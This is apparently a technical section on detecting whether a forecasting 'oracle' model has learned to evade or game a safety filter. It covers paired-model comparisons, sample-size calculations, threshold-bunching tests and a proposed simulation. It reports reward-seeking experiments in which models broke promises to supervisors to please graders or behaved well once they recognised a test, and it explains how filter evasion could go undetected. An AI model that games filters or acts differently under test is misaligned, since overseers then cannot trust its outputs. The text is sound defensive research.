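Evasion through wording needs another check because the forecasts may be identical. The reviewer can have the answers that passed the first filter checked by a second filter, or by experts, not involved in training. If the connected copy has fewer vetoes but its passing answers contain more hazards, it has probably learned to get past the first filter.

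A related experiment compares copies of a model that hold different beliefs about what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies, each on a different set of invented documents. The first set implied that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while the company's leadership values honesty, and the second implied the reverse. In a test where finishing the task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

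*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, explains why the test needs two copies of the model. Documents about a behaviour may make a model produce more of it simply by bringing it to the model's attention. Comparing two copies that were given documents about the same behaviour helps to separate that effect from the pursuit of reward.

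A reviewer could adapt the method by telling one copy of the oracle that vetoed answers always receive a score and another that they earn nothing. An oracle that only reports its beliefs should give the same forecasts in both cases. If the forecasts differ, the oracle would probably exploit any link it believed existed between veto and reward, even if the present pipeline has none.

### How many answers the comparison needs

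Suppose the recording copy triggers the filter on 0.5% of questions and the reviewer wants to detect a rise to 1% in the connected copy. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of answers needed from each copy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The test therefore needs about 4,700 answers from each copy, and the filter would stop about 23 from one and 47 from the other.

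This figure assumes the answers are independent. If the reviewer asks each question in ten wordings and the verdicts on those wordings have a correlation of 0.1, the figure rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 8,900. Giving both copies the same questions can reduce it. In the best case, the connected copy triggers the filter wherever the recording copy does, and on another 0.5% of questions. Six differences between the copies, all in this direction, would be significant at the 5% level, and about 1,600 questions would give an 80% chance of seeing at least six.

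Collecting more answers can't make up for too few training runs. In the Q-learning test by Krueger and colleagues, a fault showed up in three training runs out of five. At that rate, a test with one pair of copies would miss the fault 40% of the time, while a test with five pairs, each trained with a different random seed, would miss it only about 1% of the time.

### The pattern each fault leaves

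Once the reviewer finds a difference, varying two settings can help identify which fault caused it. These are the erasure rate ε and the constant c that fixes the score's zero point. Neither should change the forecasts of a fully trained oracle with a reading-path filter. The predictions below follow from the payoffs worked out earlier.

| Fault | Pattern in the answers | If engineers lower ε | If engineers raise c |
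|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored veto, negative scores | Vetoes gather on questions that are hard to predict | No change | Fewer vetoes |
| Unscored veto, positive scores | Answers bunch just below the threshold | No change | More bunching |
| Scored veto, positive scores | Answers bunch just above the threshold | More vetoes | More vetoes |
| Scored veto, negative scores | Answers bunch just below the threshold | More bunching | Less bunching |
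| Penalised veto | Answers bunch just below the threshold | More bunching | No change |
| Skipped updates with one overall average | Vetoes gather on questions with below-average scores | No change | No change |

When scores are negative and vetoed answers go unscored, the oracle gains most from a veto on questions where its expected error is large. The reviewer can sort the questions into five groups by the recording copy's squared error and compare the two copies' veto rates in each group. Dangerous subjects may also be hard to predict, so a high veto rate on hard questions is suspicious only if the recording copy vetoes them less often.

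**Scored veto with positive scores.** Lowering the erasure rate ε makes ordinary scoring rarer, which makes a veto more attractive, by an amount that depends on the filter. In the laboratory example with c = 10 and a sharp threshold at 48, the oracle overstates any expected yield within 1.73 of the threshold when ε is 0.5, and within 2.44 when ε is 0.01. Most of that change happens at high erasure rates, so comparing 10% with 1% would show little difference. With the gradual filter considered earlier, going from 10% to 1% raises the overstatement from about 0.25 to 1.2. The compared runs should contain equal numbers of erasures, or one copy may differ only because it has had less feedback.

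If a veto is penalised, answers bunch just below the threshold and are miscalibrated there, with outcomes higher on average than the forecasts. In the laboratory example, the oracle reports 48 when it expects a yield from 48 to 58. If those yields are equally common, the outcomes after these forecasts will average 53. Twenty scored answers of this kind would be enough to reveal such a large gap.

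### Testing for bunching at the threshold

Economists have a standard test for bunching, because people often change their behaviour to fall on the better side of a cutoff. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, gives the example of a job-training programme open only to people who earn below a limit. Some people just above the limit work fewer hours to qualify. In a simulation of 50,000 workers, the distribution of earnings was smooth without the programme, but with it too many workers earned just below the limit and too few just above.

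The test estimates how common answers are immediately on each side of the threshold, in two steps. The reviewer first draws a histogram with narrow bars, none of which crosses the threshold. The second step fits a smooth curve through the tops of the bars, separately on each side, giving most weight to the bars nearest the point of interest. Let f₋ be the height at which the left-hand curve reaches the threshold and f₊ the height at which the right-hand curve does. The size of the jump and its approximate standard error are

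θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

SE(θ) = √[(24/5) · (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (n·h)]

where n is the number of answers and h is the width of the window used for smoothing. A jump of more than about two standard errors is evidence of bunching. If the filter stops high numbers, a negative jump suggests evasion and a positive one suggests triggering.

Suppose 5,000 answers have a density of 0.06 per unit just below 48 and 0.03 just above, with a window of 2 units. The jump in log density is −0.69 and its standard error is about 0.15, so chance is a poor explanation. With only 500 answers, the standard error would be 0.49 and the same jump wouldn't be significant.

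*Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) provides free software for a newer version of the test in the statistics programs R and Stata. This version doesn't need a histogram, which removes one choice that could affect the result. It divides the difference between the two estimated densities by its standard error. The reviewer still has to choose the window or let the software choose it.

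Both versions of the test normally count an observation exactly at the threshold as above it. But the laboratory's filter passes a forecast of exactly 48, which is the number an evading oracle reports. The usual setting would therefore put evading answers on the wrong side of the threshold and make them look like attempts to trigger the filter. The reviewer can correct this by reversing the sign of every forecast and of the threshold.

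If the oracle reports only whole numbers, the smooth-curve method works poorly. Cattaneo and colleagues point to a separate test by Frandsen for such data. If most of the suspicious answers are exactly 48, the reviewer can also count the answers of 48 in both copies.

*Specification Checks*, part of an online guide to data analysis, describes a method that compares the observed distribution with an estimate of what it would have been without manipulation. The recording copy supplies that comparison directly. It also guards against a false alarm. Real yields might bunch below 48 if, say, a safety rule required the laboratory to stop there, but both copies would then show the same bunching.

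The density test can miss manipulation that goes in both directions across a threshold. McCrary imagines teachers who raise some marks and lower an equal number of others around a pass mark, which leaves the distribution smooth. An oracle that triggers the filter on hard questions and evades it on easy ones could also leave the distribution smooth, so the question-by-question comparison is still needed.

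### A proposed simulation

Before testing a large system, engineers should check whether their tests can detect a deliberately planted fault. The 26-company task from Armstrong and O'Rourke's original experiment is convenient for this. The set-up below is a proposal, and its results are predictions from the reward formulas.

The companies' expected profits when nobody reads the forecast still run from 0 to 25 in steps of 1, but each profit now includes noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The filter stops any forecast above 20, and people don't react to a veto. The erasure rate is 0.01, the penalty is 1, and the score is c minus the squared error. An honest oracle triggers the filter for five of the 26 companies.

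| Arrangement | c | Predicted forecasts | Predicted veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-path filter | 0 or 10 | Honest for every company | 19% |
| Unscored veto | 0 | Any number above 20 for every company | 100% |
| Unscored veto | 10 | 20 for companies expected to make 21 or 22; any number above 20 for those expected to make 23 to 25 | 12% |
| Scored veto | 10 | Just above 20 for companies expected to make 18 to 20 | 31% |
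| Scored veto | 0 | 20 for companies expected to make 21 to 25 | 0% |
| Penalised veto | 0 or 10 | 20 for companies expected to make 21 to 25 | 0% |

Forecasts that the table doesn't mention should be honest. The last two rows look identical when c = 0, but raising c to 10 changes the forecasts only under a scored veto, not under a penalised one. As another check, raising ε to 0.5 should lower the veto rate from 31% to 27% under a scored veto with c = 10, and raise it from 0% to 15% under a penalised veto.

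Supervised learning doesn't try out answers to see what reward they get, so engineers need to train the learner with a policy-gradient method instead. The network can keep its hidden layer of 128 units, but it should output probabilities for 301 possible answers, from 0 to 30 in steps of 0.1, instead of a single number. Training should record unscored episodes as zero, because skipping their updates would add effects of its own.

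Engineers can first check the table without any training by calculating the expected reward of all 301 answers for all 26 companies. They can then train the network ten times for each row, with different random seeds. Five million episodes would give about 1,900 erasures per company. If the network with the reading-path filter hasn't learned honest forecasts by then, the runs are too short to support conclusions about the other arrangements.

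Krueger and colleagues used similarly tiny tasks because it is hard to tell why a learner fails to exploit an incentive in a complicated task. The learner may not detect the incentive, or may detect it but lack the capacity, training or luck to act on it. A simple task rules out most of these explanations. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models with known faults. After training that rewarded cheating, one open model's shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

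### What the tests can miss

A capable oracle may behave well because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

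Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which a model's stated suspicion of a test had little effect on its behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a conflict between grader and user, took it for a test and chose the answer that would look good. Partly for this reason, they put the beliefs into the model by fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt.

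The reviewer can make a test harder to recognise by using ordinary questions in their usual format and order. If the system is already in use, its stored forecasts from normal operation are better evidence than a special test, provided that the reviewer opens erased answers only after scoring and training are over.

Rare hazards are harder to test for. Distinguishing a veto rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% takes about 47,000 answers per copy, ten times as many as before. Checking calibration takes longer still because it needs scored answers. In the earlier example of a service that receives 100,000 questions a month, only about 5 hazardous answers a month reach the scorer, so collecting 100 of them would take 20 months. Even if 300 hazardous questions show no evasion, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

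Engineers can get more data by applying a stand-in filter to something common and harmless, such as rainfall forecasts above 10 millimetres. If the stand-in uses the same code as the real filter, it can reveal a faulty link between veto and reward within days. It can't show how the oracle treats a nerve agent recipe, because the oracle may have learned to disguise chemical instructions without learning to disguise rainfall forecasts.
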